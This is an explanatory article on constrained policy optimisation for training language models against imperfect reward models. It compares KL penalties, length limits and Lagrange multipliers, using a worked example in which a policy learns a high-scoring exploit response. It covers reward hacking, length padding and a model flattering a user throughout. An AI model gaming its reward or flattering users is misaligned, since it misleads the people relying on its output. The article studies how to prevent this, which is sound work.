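# Constrained policy optimisation against reward models: limits on KL divergence, length and diversity

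## Training a language model against an imperfect reward model

Constrained policy optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model to maximise a measure of quality within explicit limits. The limits may apply to how far the model moves from its starting point, how long and varied its responses are, or how high it scores. Developers use them because the measure is usually faulty. No formula separates good answers to an open question from bad ones, so the score comes from a second model trained on human judgements. A language model trained long enough against that score tends to find bad responses that score well.

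The usual setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model on the reward model's scores. In this last step the language model is called the policy, and it is best thought of as a probability distribution over the possible responses to a prompt. A frozen copy of the model from the start of this step usually serves as the reference model, against which developers measure how far the policy has moved.

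### From preferences to a score

Reward models learn from comparisons between responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, an early assistant model. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model was a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$.

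The Bradley–Terry model of preference links these numbers to people's choices. It sets the probability that someone prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being the one the labeller chooses. A one-point lead raises a response's chance to 73%, and a five-point lead raises it to 99.3%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the response the labeller chose and $y_r$ the one they rejected. A one-point lead for the chosen response gives a loss of 0.31, and a one-point lead for the rejected response gives a loss of 1.31. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, calls this procedure logistic regression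 on reward differences.

Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing, and a score of 6 has no meaning on its own. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged 0. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that the choice of responses to compare determines which distinctions the reward model can learn.

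People also disagree with each other. The labellers who produced the InstructGPT data agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. This accuracy is close to the best one could expect, given how often the labellers disagreed. But these figures apply to the kinds of responses that labellers ranked, and a policy in training soon produces other kinds.

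### The training loop

Ouyang and colleagues trained their policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) first tested PPO on simulated robots and Atari games. One round of PPO on a language model goes as follows.

1. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each response.
3. The algorithm turns each score into an advantage, which measures how much better the response did than expected. In PPO the expectation comes from a value function, a further network that learns to predict the reward.
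4. Gradient steps make the tokens with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. The next round starts from the updated policy.

Several gradient steps on one batch can carry the policy too far, so PPO clips the incentive. Let $\rho$ be the new probability of a token divided by its probability when the policy wrote the batch, and $A$ the advantage. PPO maximises the average of

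$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, making a good token more than 1.2 times as probable as before does not increase the objective any further. Schulman and colleagues tested this setting on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with this setting and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty.

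*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that clipping restricts the incentive to change the policy but does not bound the probability ratio. Clipping therefore does not limit how far the policy can drift. The ratio also compares the policy only with that of the latest round, so changes can accumulate over rounds. For example, if each response is treated as a single action, a response whose probability starts at 0.001 and grows by a factor of 1.2 every round passes 0.5 after 35 rounds.

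A value function is typically about as large as the policy, and training it takes memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which doesn't need one. The policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 in the DeepSeekMath experiments. GRPO calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the response's score, then dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The rest of the training loop, including clipping, stays much the same.

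Both recipes also subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Ouyang and colleagues added theirs to reduce over-optimisation of the reward model. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) observe that some recent recipes omit the penalty on tasks with a verifiable reward, which comes from a rule or checker, such as a test of the final answer to a sum.

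### KL divergence and entropy

The penalty rests on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a given prompt it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

the expected log ratio of the two probabilities, with responses drawn from the policy. Natural logarithms give the result in nats. Suppose that a prompt has two possible responses, that the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and that the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is $0.9 \log 1.8 + 0.1 \log 0.2 = 0.368$ nats. Swapping the roles of the two models gives 0.511, so the order matters. Identical distributions give 0.

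Real prompts have far too many possible responses to list, so training estimates the sum from samples. The plain log ratio is a noisy estimate and can be negative for a single sample. In the example, it is 0.588 for the first response and −1.609 for the second. For each token, *DeepSeekMath* instead computes $u - \log u - 1$, where $u$ is the reference probability divided by the policy's. This is never negative and has the same average. Its values for the two responses are 0.143 and 2.391, and weighting them by 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.368 again.

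A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log ratio is the sum of its tokens' log ratios. An average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over 100 tokens and 4 nats over 400.

Entropy measures how spread out the policy is, with no reference model involved:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log \pi(y).$$

A policy that chooses between two responses with equal probability has an entropy of 0.693 nats. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy falls to 0.325 nats, and if the policy always gives the same response, the entropy is 0.

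### One prompt, five responses

Training optimises a score called the proxy reward. This score is meant to measure the true reward, which is the actual quality of a response and in practice can't be observed directly. In a small invented example where both are visible, one prompt has five possible responses, and the table gives the reference model's probability for each.

| Response | Description | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward | Length (tokens) |
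|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | plain correct answer | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| B | correct answer in other words | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 120 |
| C | padded correct answer | 0.20 | 2 | 0.8 | 400 |
| D | poor answer | 0.299 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| E | exploit | 0.001 | 6 | −1 | 300 |

The reference model's average proxy reward is $0.30 + 0.20 + 0.40 + 0 + 0.006 = 0.906$. Its average true reward is $0.30 + 0.20 + 0.16 + 0 - 0.001 = 0.659$. Its responses average 158 tokens, and its entropy is 1.37 nats.

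The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists two faults that correspond to C and E. Length bias raises the score of C, and distribution shift raises the score of E, because the policy produces responses unlike those from which the reward model learned. The preference data would do little to correct E's absurd-looking score of 6. If labellers ranked sets of nine responses from the reference model, fewer than 1% of the rankings would contain an E. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same connection and predicts the worst damage where the reward model had limited preference data.

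The policy generates many more responses than the labellers saw. With 64 responses to a group, about 6% of groups contain at least one E before training has changed the policy. In a smaller group of A, C, D and E, the average proxy reward is 2.25 and the standard deviation is 2.28, so GRPO assigns E an advantage of +1.65 and A one of −0.55. The update makes A, the plain correct answer, less likely because the group also contains E, an exploit.

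If training simply maximises the proxy, the optimal policy always gives E, which has a proxy reward of 6 and a true reward of −1. This is because the expected proxy reward is an average of the five scores weighted by the policy's probabilities, so it is highest when all the probability is on the largest score. E's reference probability of 0.001 affects how long training takes to come across E, but not which policy is optimal.

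The policy may well improve at first. If it moves all of D's probability to C, the proxy reward rises from 0.906 to 1.504 and the true reward from 0.659 to 0.898. After that, each percentage point of probability it moves from C to E adds 0.04 to the proxy reward and subtracts 0.018 from the true reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues measured such a turning point in 2023, as a KL divergence beyond which the true reward declines.

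### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking, or over-optimisation, here means that the proxy reward rises while the true reward stalls or falls. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does worse on new examples than on its training examples by the same measure. An over-optimised policy can score as well on the proxy reward with new prompts as with its training prompts.

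Formal definitions of reward hacking differ. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Almost no useful proxy meets this standard if the policy can mix responses freely. The proxy in the table would fail even without E, since moving probability from A to C raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this standard too restrictive and argues that a definition should separate reasonable proxies from irrelevant ones and set a threshold for the true reward. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the resulting test, hacking is possible if a proxy correlates with the true reward on the reference model's behaviour but the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true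 reward than the reference model. In the table, the correlation is 0.68, and the proxy-maximising policy earns a true reward of −1, compared with 0.659 for the reference model.

A table without E would contain no hacking under this stricter test, because the optimal policy would always give the padded answer C, whose true reward of 0.8 is still above the reference model's average. The looser sense is more useful for studying limits on length, since it also covers the true reward lost when the policy gives C instead of A.

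The true reward can collapse even when the judge is given the correct solution. This happened when Ackermann and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics, with a larger Qwen model judging its answers. Rule-based rewards can also fail. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to failed training runs, describes cases in which the reward for correct formatting reaches its maximum while accuracy stays at zero.

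### The visible symptoms

Developers cannot observe the true reward during training, but on every batch they can measure the policy's divergence from the reference model, the length of its responses and their variety. In the table, when the policy settles on E, the KL divergence rises from 0 to 6.91 nats, the average length rises from 158 to 300 tokens, and the entropy falls from 1.37 nats to 0.

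Real runs show similar patterns. *What Broke & Why* describes "repetition hacking", in which the reward holds steady or climbs while the KL divergence rises and the text decays into loops, usually between steps 50 and 150. It also describes a less obvious failure, in which the median length keeps rising while correctness levels off. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that the average response to legal and finance tasks grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to about 4,900 during training without an effective KL penalty.

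None of this proves that the reward is faulty. The longer responses in that last experiment might contain useful elaboration, and according to the paper, its data cannot settle whether they do. In another of its runs, training went wrong and responses shrank from 808 tokens to about one. In the table, a policy that always gives A has the highest possible true reward, but its KL divergence is 1.20 nats and its entropy is 0, the same entropy as the policy that always gives E. Optimising any reward with a single best response reduces diversity, whether or not the reward is accurate.

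A fault can also barely show in these measurements. A flattering answer, for example, need not be long, strange or repetitive. Lambert recalls that after the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model validated a user who felt like both a god and a prophet. He suggests that preference data can reinforce such flattery by giving too much weight to a supportive tone.

The symptoms also overlap, since longer responses tend to accumulate more KL divergence. Limiting any one of them does not correct the reward model's errors. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting a single bias redirects optimisation pressure elsewhere. A ban on responses over 350 tokens would have that effect here, because it would rule out the padded answer C but still leave E, at 300 tokens, with the highest score.

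## Constraints and penalties: how they differ

A developer can use either a penalty or a constraint to keep a policy close to the reference model or to keep its answers short. A penalty subtracts a fixed multiple of the divergence or length from the reward. A constraint sets a limit on the divergence or length, and training maximises the reward within that limit. The PPO and GRPO recipes described above use penalties. For many problems, a suitable penalty and a suitable limit give exactly the same policy, but they stop being equivalent in several situations, including a common one, when the reward model is retrained.

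### The constrained problem

With prompts $x$ drawn from the training set and responses $y$ drawn from the policy, the constrained problem is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c_i(x,y)] \le b_i, \qquad i = 1,\dots,m.$$

Each cost $c_i$ measures something the developer wants to restrict, such as the number of tokens, and $b_i$ is the limit on it. A lower limit, such as a minimum average safety score, can be written in the same form by negating both sides.

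Reinforcement learning researchers study this as a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023), which applies this framework to language models, the state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and each action adds its token to the text. The constrained version has several reward functions, one of which sets the objective while the others restrict what policies can do (*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, 2020). Reward models usually score only complete responses, so a whole response can be treated as a single action here.

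KL divergence and entropy fit this framework less well than length does, because a response has the same number of tokens whatever the policy, while its log ratio depends on the policy's own probabilities. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) studies a wider class of problems, where the goal is a convex function of how often the policy visits each state and takes each action. The class includes constrained Markov decision processes, and the paper shows that a stationary reward function, which depends only on the state and the action, cannot express its goals. A penalty with a fixed weight on length is a reward function of that kind, so there is reason to doubt that penalties can do everything limits can.

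### The Lagrangian and the conditions for an optimum

The Lagrangian combines the reward and the limits in a single expression, with a multiplier $\lambda_i \ge 0$ for each limit:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \sum_i \lambda_i\big(\mathbb{E}[c_i(x,y)] - b_i\big).$$

For fixed multipliers, the terms $\lambda_i b_i$ are constants, and maximising $L$ over policies is the same as maximising the penalised reward $r - \sum_i \lambda_i c_i$. In the constrained problem, however, the multipliers are unknowns. A policy and a set of non-negative multipliers solve the problem if they satisfy three conditions:

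- the policy maximises $L$ at those multipliers;
- the policy stays within every limit;
- each multiplier is zero unless the policy sits exactly at the corresponding limit.

Optimisation textbooks call the last condition complementary slackness. These conditions are sufficient for a policy to be optimal because any other policy within the limits has a reward no higher than its own $L$. That $L$ is no higher than the solution's $L$, which equals the solution's reward by complementary slackness.

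Such multipliers don't always exist, but they do if the problem is concave in the policy and some policy meets every limit with room to spare. The second requirement is known as Slater's condition. A KL limit above zero always meets it, because the reference model has a divergence of 0. In the five-response example, a limit of 80 tokens on the mean length fails the condition. D, the poor answer, is exactly 80 tokens long and the other responses are longer, so the only policy within the limit always gives D, which leaves no room to spare.

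### The best policy within a KL limit

Take a single prompt and one limit, a KL divergence of at most $K$ nats. By convention the multiplier on this limit is $\beta$. A further multiplier $\nu$ keeps the probabilities summing to 1, and the Lagrangian becomes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\Big(\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - K\Big) - \nu\Big(\sum_y \pi(y) - 1\Big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

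$$r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \beta - \nu = 0.$$

Only the first two terms vary between responses. Solving for $\pi(y)$ therefore gives the reference probability times an exponential, divided by a constant $Z$ that makes the total 1:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

In *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026) solve the reverse problem of minimising the KL divergence subject to a floor on the reward. Their solution has the same form as before, with $1/\beta$ as the multiplier on the floor. In *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) show that the optimum also keeps this form when limits on costs are added, with the penalised reward in place of $r$.

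With $\beta = 2$, multiplying the reference probability by the exponential gives 0.495, 0.330, 0.544, 0.299 and 0.020 for responses A to E. These products add up to 1.687, and dividing each by that total gives the second row of the table.

| $\beta$ | A | B | C (padded) | D (poor) | E (exploit) | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference | 30.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 29.9% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
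| 2 | 29.3% | 19.5% | 32.2% | 17.7% | 1.2% | 0.08 | 1.20 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 23.0% | 15.4% | 41.8% | 8.4% | 11.4% | 0.64 | 1.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 0.8% | 6.1% | 0.2% | 91.6% | 6.10 | 5.64 | −0.85 |

With $\beta = 2$ the policy mostly moves probability from D to C, and both rewards improve on the reference model. With $\beta = 1$ the proxy reward rises further, but the true reward falls below the reference model's. The deterioration is abrupt because the odds depend exponentially on $1/\beta$. E outscores A by 5 points, which multiplies its odds relative to A by $e^{5/\beta}$: about 12 at $\beta = 2$, 148 at $\beta = 1$ and 22,000 at $\beta = 0.5$. The reference model makes A 300 times as likely as E, so E overtakes A once $\beta$ falls below about 0.88.

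### The multiplier as a price

Relaxing the KL limit by a small amount $\delta$ adds $\beta\delta$ to the Lagrangian and raises the best achievable reward by the same amount. The multiplier $\beta$ is therefore the reward gained per extra nat of KL allowed. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) interpret the multiplier on a harm limit in the same way in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, and call it a "shadow price for harmfulness".

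In the table, the proxy reward rises by 0.70 points and the divergence by 0.56 nats between $\beta = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. The slope is about 1.25 points per nat, which lies between the two values of $\beta$, as expected. Between $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$ the slope is 0.68, so each further nat adds less reward than the one before. The policy that always gives E has the highest possible score and a divergence of 6.91 nats, so loosening the limit beyond that adds no reward.

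These rates measure gains in proxy reward. Moving from $\beta = 2$ to $\beta = 1$ raises the proxy reward by 1.25 points per nat, but the true reward falls by 0.13. A high multiplier shows that the limit is holding back the proxy reward a great deal, which is equally consistent with a limit that is too tight and one that is preventing the policy from exploiting the reward model.

### When a penalty and a limit agree

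Any policy that maximises a penalised reward also solves some constrained problem. Suppose the policy that maximises $r - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$ ends up 0.64 nats from the reference model. If another policy within 0.64 nats had a higher reward, it would also have a higher penalised reward, which contradicts the first policy being the maximiser. So the first policy is also optimal under a limit of 0.64 nats. The argument does not require concavity, and it works for length or any other penalised quantity.

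The converse, that every limit can be reproduced by some penalty, requires further assumptions. For any multipliers, the highest value of the Lagrangian is at least as high as the best reward within the limits. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest of these upper bounds and that best reward. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved the central result, that the gap is zero for constrained reinforcement learning if the rewards are bounded and Slater's condition holds, even though the problem is not concave in the policy when an episode has many steps.

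Paternain and colleagues base their proof on mixing policies. Suppose one policy is the best for a limit of 100 tokens and another is the best for a limit of 300. Choosing between them by coin toss for each answer gives a mean length of at most 200 and a mean reward halfway between theirs. The best policy for a limit of 200 does at least that well, so the curve of best reward against limit is concave. At any chosen limit, a straight line can therefore touch the curve without crossing it, and the slope of that line is the multiplier. They conclude that penalties and limits trace the same Pareto front, the set of policies that no other policy beats on one quantity without losing on another.

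They add that the relation between weights and limits isn't trivial and that stating the limits is often much simpler. One has to solve the problem to find out that a limit of 0.64 nats corresponds to $\beta = 1$.

### The same coefficient on a different scale

Suppose a developer retrains the reward model and every score doubles, leaving the ranking of the responses unchanged. With the penalty coefficient fixed at $\beta = 2$, the exponent becomes $2r/2$, and the policy moves from the second row of the table to the third. Its divergence rises from 0.08 to 0.64 nats, and the exploit's share rises from 1.2% to 11.4%. With a limit of 0.08 nats, the policy stays the same and the multiplier doubles from 2 to 4.

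Such changes of scale are common. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gaps between scores widen when labellers agree more often. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue more generally in *Position* that a coefficient has no meaning on its own, because it weighs quantities with different units against each other. A value that works for one architecture or task may fail for another.

Normalising the scores removes part of the problem. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, which cancels the doubling if the KL penalty is a separate term in the objective. But it also makes the effective coefficient vary between prompts, because a penalty of $\beta$ on normalised scores is equivalent to a penalty of $\beta$ times the group's standard deviation on the original scores.

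### Limits that require a mixture

Some recent recipes for verifiable rewards drop the KL term. If we do the same here and the only limit is a mean length of at most 200 tokens, the policy with the highest mean proxy reward gives A (100 tokens, score 1) half the time and E (300 tokens, score 6) the other half. Its mean length is exactly 200 tokens and its mean proxy reward is 3.5.

No fixed length penalty makes this policy the unique optimum. With a penalty below 0.025 points per token, the best policy always gives E. Between 0.025 and 0.05 it always gives A, and above 0.05 it always gives D. At exactly 0.025, A, E and every mixture of them have the same penalised score of −1.5, so the penalty doesn't determine which of these policies to use. The duality gap is still zero, and 0.025 is still the correct Lagrange multiplier, since raising the limit to 201 tokens would raise the best achievable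 proxy reward by 0.025, to 3.525.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same failure in a patrol task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a middle region between them. The best policy chooses at random between the two moves available in each region. If the weights on the two outer regions are both below 1, an agent that maximises the weighted reward spends half its time in the middle. If one weight is above 1 and exceeds the other, the agent never leaves that region. If both weights are exactly 1, every policy earns the same weighted reward.

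They argue that such cases are likely to be widespread. A decision process without constraints always has a deterministic optimal policy, but one with constraints often does not. In their simulation, weights that rose and fell during the run produced an average of exactly one third, but no single iteration hit that target, so a developer who deployed the last checkpoint would miss it.

Adding a KL penalty alongside the length limit breaks the ties, because the objective then has a single best policy for each set of multipliers. With $\beta = 1$, a length penalty of about 0.0026 points per token reduces the mean length from 249 tokens to 200. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that, in the space of distributions, the right multipliers uniquely recover the optimal policy. The KL penalty helps less as $\beta$ shrinks, because Chittepu and colleagues' formulas imply that the average of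 a constrained quantity responds to its multiplier in proportion to the quantity's variance divided by $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.01$, the solution for 200 tokens is again very nearly the mixture of A and E, but raising the length penalty by 0.0001 points per token cuts the mean length to 124. The length penalty would have to be accurate to the fifth decimal place, which makes it useless in practice.

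### Policies with neural networks inside

The results so far assume that the policy's probabilities can be chosen freely. But training changes the weights of a neural network, and the problem is not concave in those weights. Ramirez and colleagues use a one-variable example to show what can go wrong. They minimise $\cos x$ subject to $\sin x \le 0.5$, for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$. The solution is $x = \pi/6$, where $\cos x$ is 0.87. A penalised version minimises $\cos x + c\sin x$. If $c$ is below 1, the minimum is at $\pi/2$, where $\sin x$ is 1, twice the limit. If $c$ is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where $\sin x$ is below the limit but $\cos x$ is 1, its worst value. At $c = 1$ the two endpoints tie and $\pi/6$ still isn't a minimum, whereas in the length example the tied policies included the right answer.

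Randomising, like the coin toss in the proof above, would help here too. Choosing 0 half the time and $\pi/2$ half the time gives an average $\sin x$ of 0.5 and an average $\cos x$ of 0.5, which is lower, and so better, than 0.87. Randomising is harder with networks, because averaging the weights of two networks does not average their output probabilities. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that an average of successive policies can recover the optimum, but storing the whole sequence of parameters is impractical.

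A network flexible enough to imitate any distribution closely should lose little. Paternain and colleagues show that the loss can be made arbitrarily small with a good enough network. Zhang and colleagues bound the duality gap for language models by

$$(M + \beta + M\lVert\lambda\rVert_1)\,\nu,$$

where $M$ is the largest absolute value of the reward or of any constraint function, $\lVert\lambda\rVert_1$ is the sum of the multipliers for slightly tightened limits, and $\nu$ measures how far the network may be from imitating an arbitrary policy. With $M = 6$, $\beta = 1$, multipliers that sum to 1 and $\nu = 0.01$, the gap is at most 0.13 points.

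This is somewhat reassuring about large models, but Zhang and colleagues assume that $\nu$ is small and do not measure it. They assume this because large networks are universal approximators and aligned models stay close to the reference. The bound also applies to the best weights for given multipliers, and gradient descent may find worse ones.

### What exactly the limit applies to

"At most 200 tokens" could mean several things that permit very different behaviour. All the problems above limit an average. An average limit of 200 tokens allows the even mixture of A and E, which has a true reward of 0. If no single response may exceed 200 tokens, C and E are excluded, and the best policy gives A or B, with proxy and true rewards both equal to 1. This limit rules out the exploit only because the exploit happens to be 300 tokens long.

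A limit on the rate of violations falls between the two. If at most 5% of responses may exceed 200 tokens, the best policy gives E 5% of the time and A or B otherwise, for a proxy reward of 1.25 and a true reward of 0.90. The rate is the average of a cost that is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, so the Lagrangian handles it without changes. But the rate ignores how bad each violation is, so a response of 30,000 tokens counts the same as one of 201.

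Bans on individual responses are the hardest constraints to reproduce with penalties. Under the exponential formula, any response with nonzero reference probability keeps a nonzero probability under any finite penalty. At $\beta = 1$, subtracting 5 points from E's score cuts its share from 11.4% to 0.09%. To enforce a strict ban, the developer has to make the response impossible to generate, for example by stopping generation at the 200th token.

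Zhang et al. and Chittepu et al. both average their limits over the whole prompt distribution. Suppose that half the prompts have the scores in the table and the other half have those scores doubled, with an average KL limit of 0.36 nats over all prompts. The optimum then applies the same coefficient, $\beta = 2$, to every prompt. The policy moves 0.08 nats on the first half and 0.64 on the second, where the exploit's probability reaches 11.4%. A limit of 0.36 nats on each prompt would give both halves the same policy, with the exploit at 6.2%. An average limit therefore concentrates the movement on prompts with the widest gaps between scores. Those may be the prompts where there is most to gain, or the ones where the reward model is most wrong.

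Some work on safety goes beyond limiting expected cost. Chittepu and colleagues describe one method that requires a high-confidence guarantee and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs. Their own method still limits the average cost, and they call this limit a soft constraint.

A limit can also be an equality. An equality and an inequality have the same effect when the inequality binds, but differ when it is slack. In the example, limiting mean length to at most 350 tokens has no effect, because the highest-scoring response has 300. Requiring a mean of exactly 350 tokens would force the policy to give the 400-token answer C half the time, which would lower the mean proxy reward by 2 points. The multiplier on an equality can be negative, as it is here, because each extra token of required length lowers the achievable reward by 0.04 points.

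Moskovitz and colleagues had to choose between a minimum and an equality constraint when they trained with several reward models and wanted each score to reach a target and go no further. An equality constraint holds each score at its target. With a minimum, the weight on a score can fall to zero once the score is high enough, which simplifies training, but the score may keep rising as the policy improves on the others.

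### The case for constraints, and the replies

Ramirez and colleagues argue that a fixed penalty is the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable, partly because finding a suitable coefficient takes repeated training runs. In one experiment, at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero, but not many more than half. Finding a coefficient that achieved this took seven training runs, two to bracket it and five to narrow it down. For a language model, each of these would be a full reinforcement learning run.

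In a second experiment, Ramirez and colleagues compared penalties with adaptive multipliers on a classifier that had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one of two classes. They tried 20 penalty coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or below, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. They then used the same 20 values as step sizes for a multiplier that is adjusted during training, and 15 of them brought the average to the 70% target. Accuracy was 84% at the target, compared with 74% for the nearest penalty that met the requirement. They acknowledge that a finer search between two neighbouring coefficients might well have found a penalty that worked. The task is also tiny, with runs of under six seconds, so it illustrates that the methods differ in sensitivity to the chosen value but doesn't show how large the difference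 would be for a language model.

Another argument for constraints is that they improve accountability. Anyone can check a stated limit against the finished model, and loosening it is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty coefficient also loosens the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning.

One reply is that a limit may be impossible to meet. No response in the table has fewer than 80 tokens, so a limit of 70 on the mean length would make the multiplier grow indefinitely. The policy would drift towards always giving D, a poor answer, and still break the limit. With a moderate fixed penalty, the policy would have settled on some compromise. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a multiplier that never stops growing is a useful warning sign, though this holds only if someone is monitoring it.

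Constraints also require more choices than penalties. The developer must set each limit and a step size for its multiplier, plus damping settings if training oscillates. Ramirez and colleagues accept that tuning these for every new problem discourages adoption. They argue that a badly chosen step size still leaves the developer solving the right problem, though poorly, whereas a badly chosen penalty coefficient changes the problem itself. They also accept that a policy may meet a limit on its training data and break it on new data, though penalties offer no better protection.

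The argument is stronger for some quantities than for others. A length limit often has an outside justification, such as limited computing resources or limited time to read, but a KL limit has none, because nobody needs a model to be within 10 nats of its starting point for its own sake. Ramirez and colleagues themselves say that penalties may suit "proxy quantities for which no clear threshold is available". The scaling problem still favours a KL limit, because a limit of 0.08 nats, however arbitrary, means the same thing after the reward model's scores double.

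## How a limit is enforced during training

A developer who sets a limit of 200 tokens rarely knows in advance which multiplier will enforce it, because that depends on the reward model, the prompts and the reference model. Most methods therefore adjust the multiplier during training, raising it while the policy breaks the limit and lowering it when the policy is well within the limit.

### One primal-dual step

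Take a limit of $d$ tokens on the mean length. Primal-dual training adds a measurement and an update to the usual PPO or GRPO loop:

1. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores the responses, and the training program counts their tokens. The violation is the mean length $\hat c$ minus $d$.
3. The policy takes one or more gradient steps on the combined signal $r - \lambda c$, together with any KL penalty.
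4. The multiplier moves in proportion to the violation, with a step size $\eta$, and never goes below zero:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat c - d)\big).$$

In the five-response example with a KL penalty of $\beta = 1$, the best policy without a length penalty averages 249 tokens. With a limit of 200 tokens and $\eta = 0.00001$, the first update raises the multiplier from 0 to 0.00049. This lowers the combined score of the padded answer C from 2 to 1.80 and that of the plain answer A from 1 to 0.95, so C's lead shrinks from 1 point to 0.85. The multiplier keeps rising to about 0.0026, where the mean length reaches 200 tokens.

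The policy takes only a few gradient steps between changes to the multiplier. The violation is therefore measured before the policy has finished adapting to the current multiplier, which causes most of the method's problems.

### The adaptive KL controller

An early version for language models had a more modest purpose than safety. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style. They noticed that runs with the same KL coefficient but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences, which made the models hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let the coefficient adjust:

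$$e_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL}_t - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t).$$

With a target of 6 nats and a starting coefficient of 0.1, four updates might go as follows.

| Measured KL (nats) | Relative error | Error after clipping | New $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | +0.50 | +0.20 | 0.1020 |
| 7.5 | +0.25 | +0.20 | 0.1040 |
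| 6.6 | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0.1051 |
| 5.7 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.1046 |

Each update changes $\beta$ by at most 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates. That is a small fraction of a run, which had about 1,950 batches in the style experiments, but slow enough that noise in one batch has little effect. However, $\beta$ increases by the same 2% whether the policy has drifted to 9 nats or 60.

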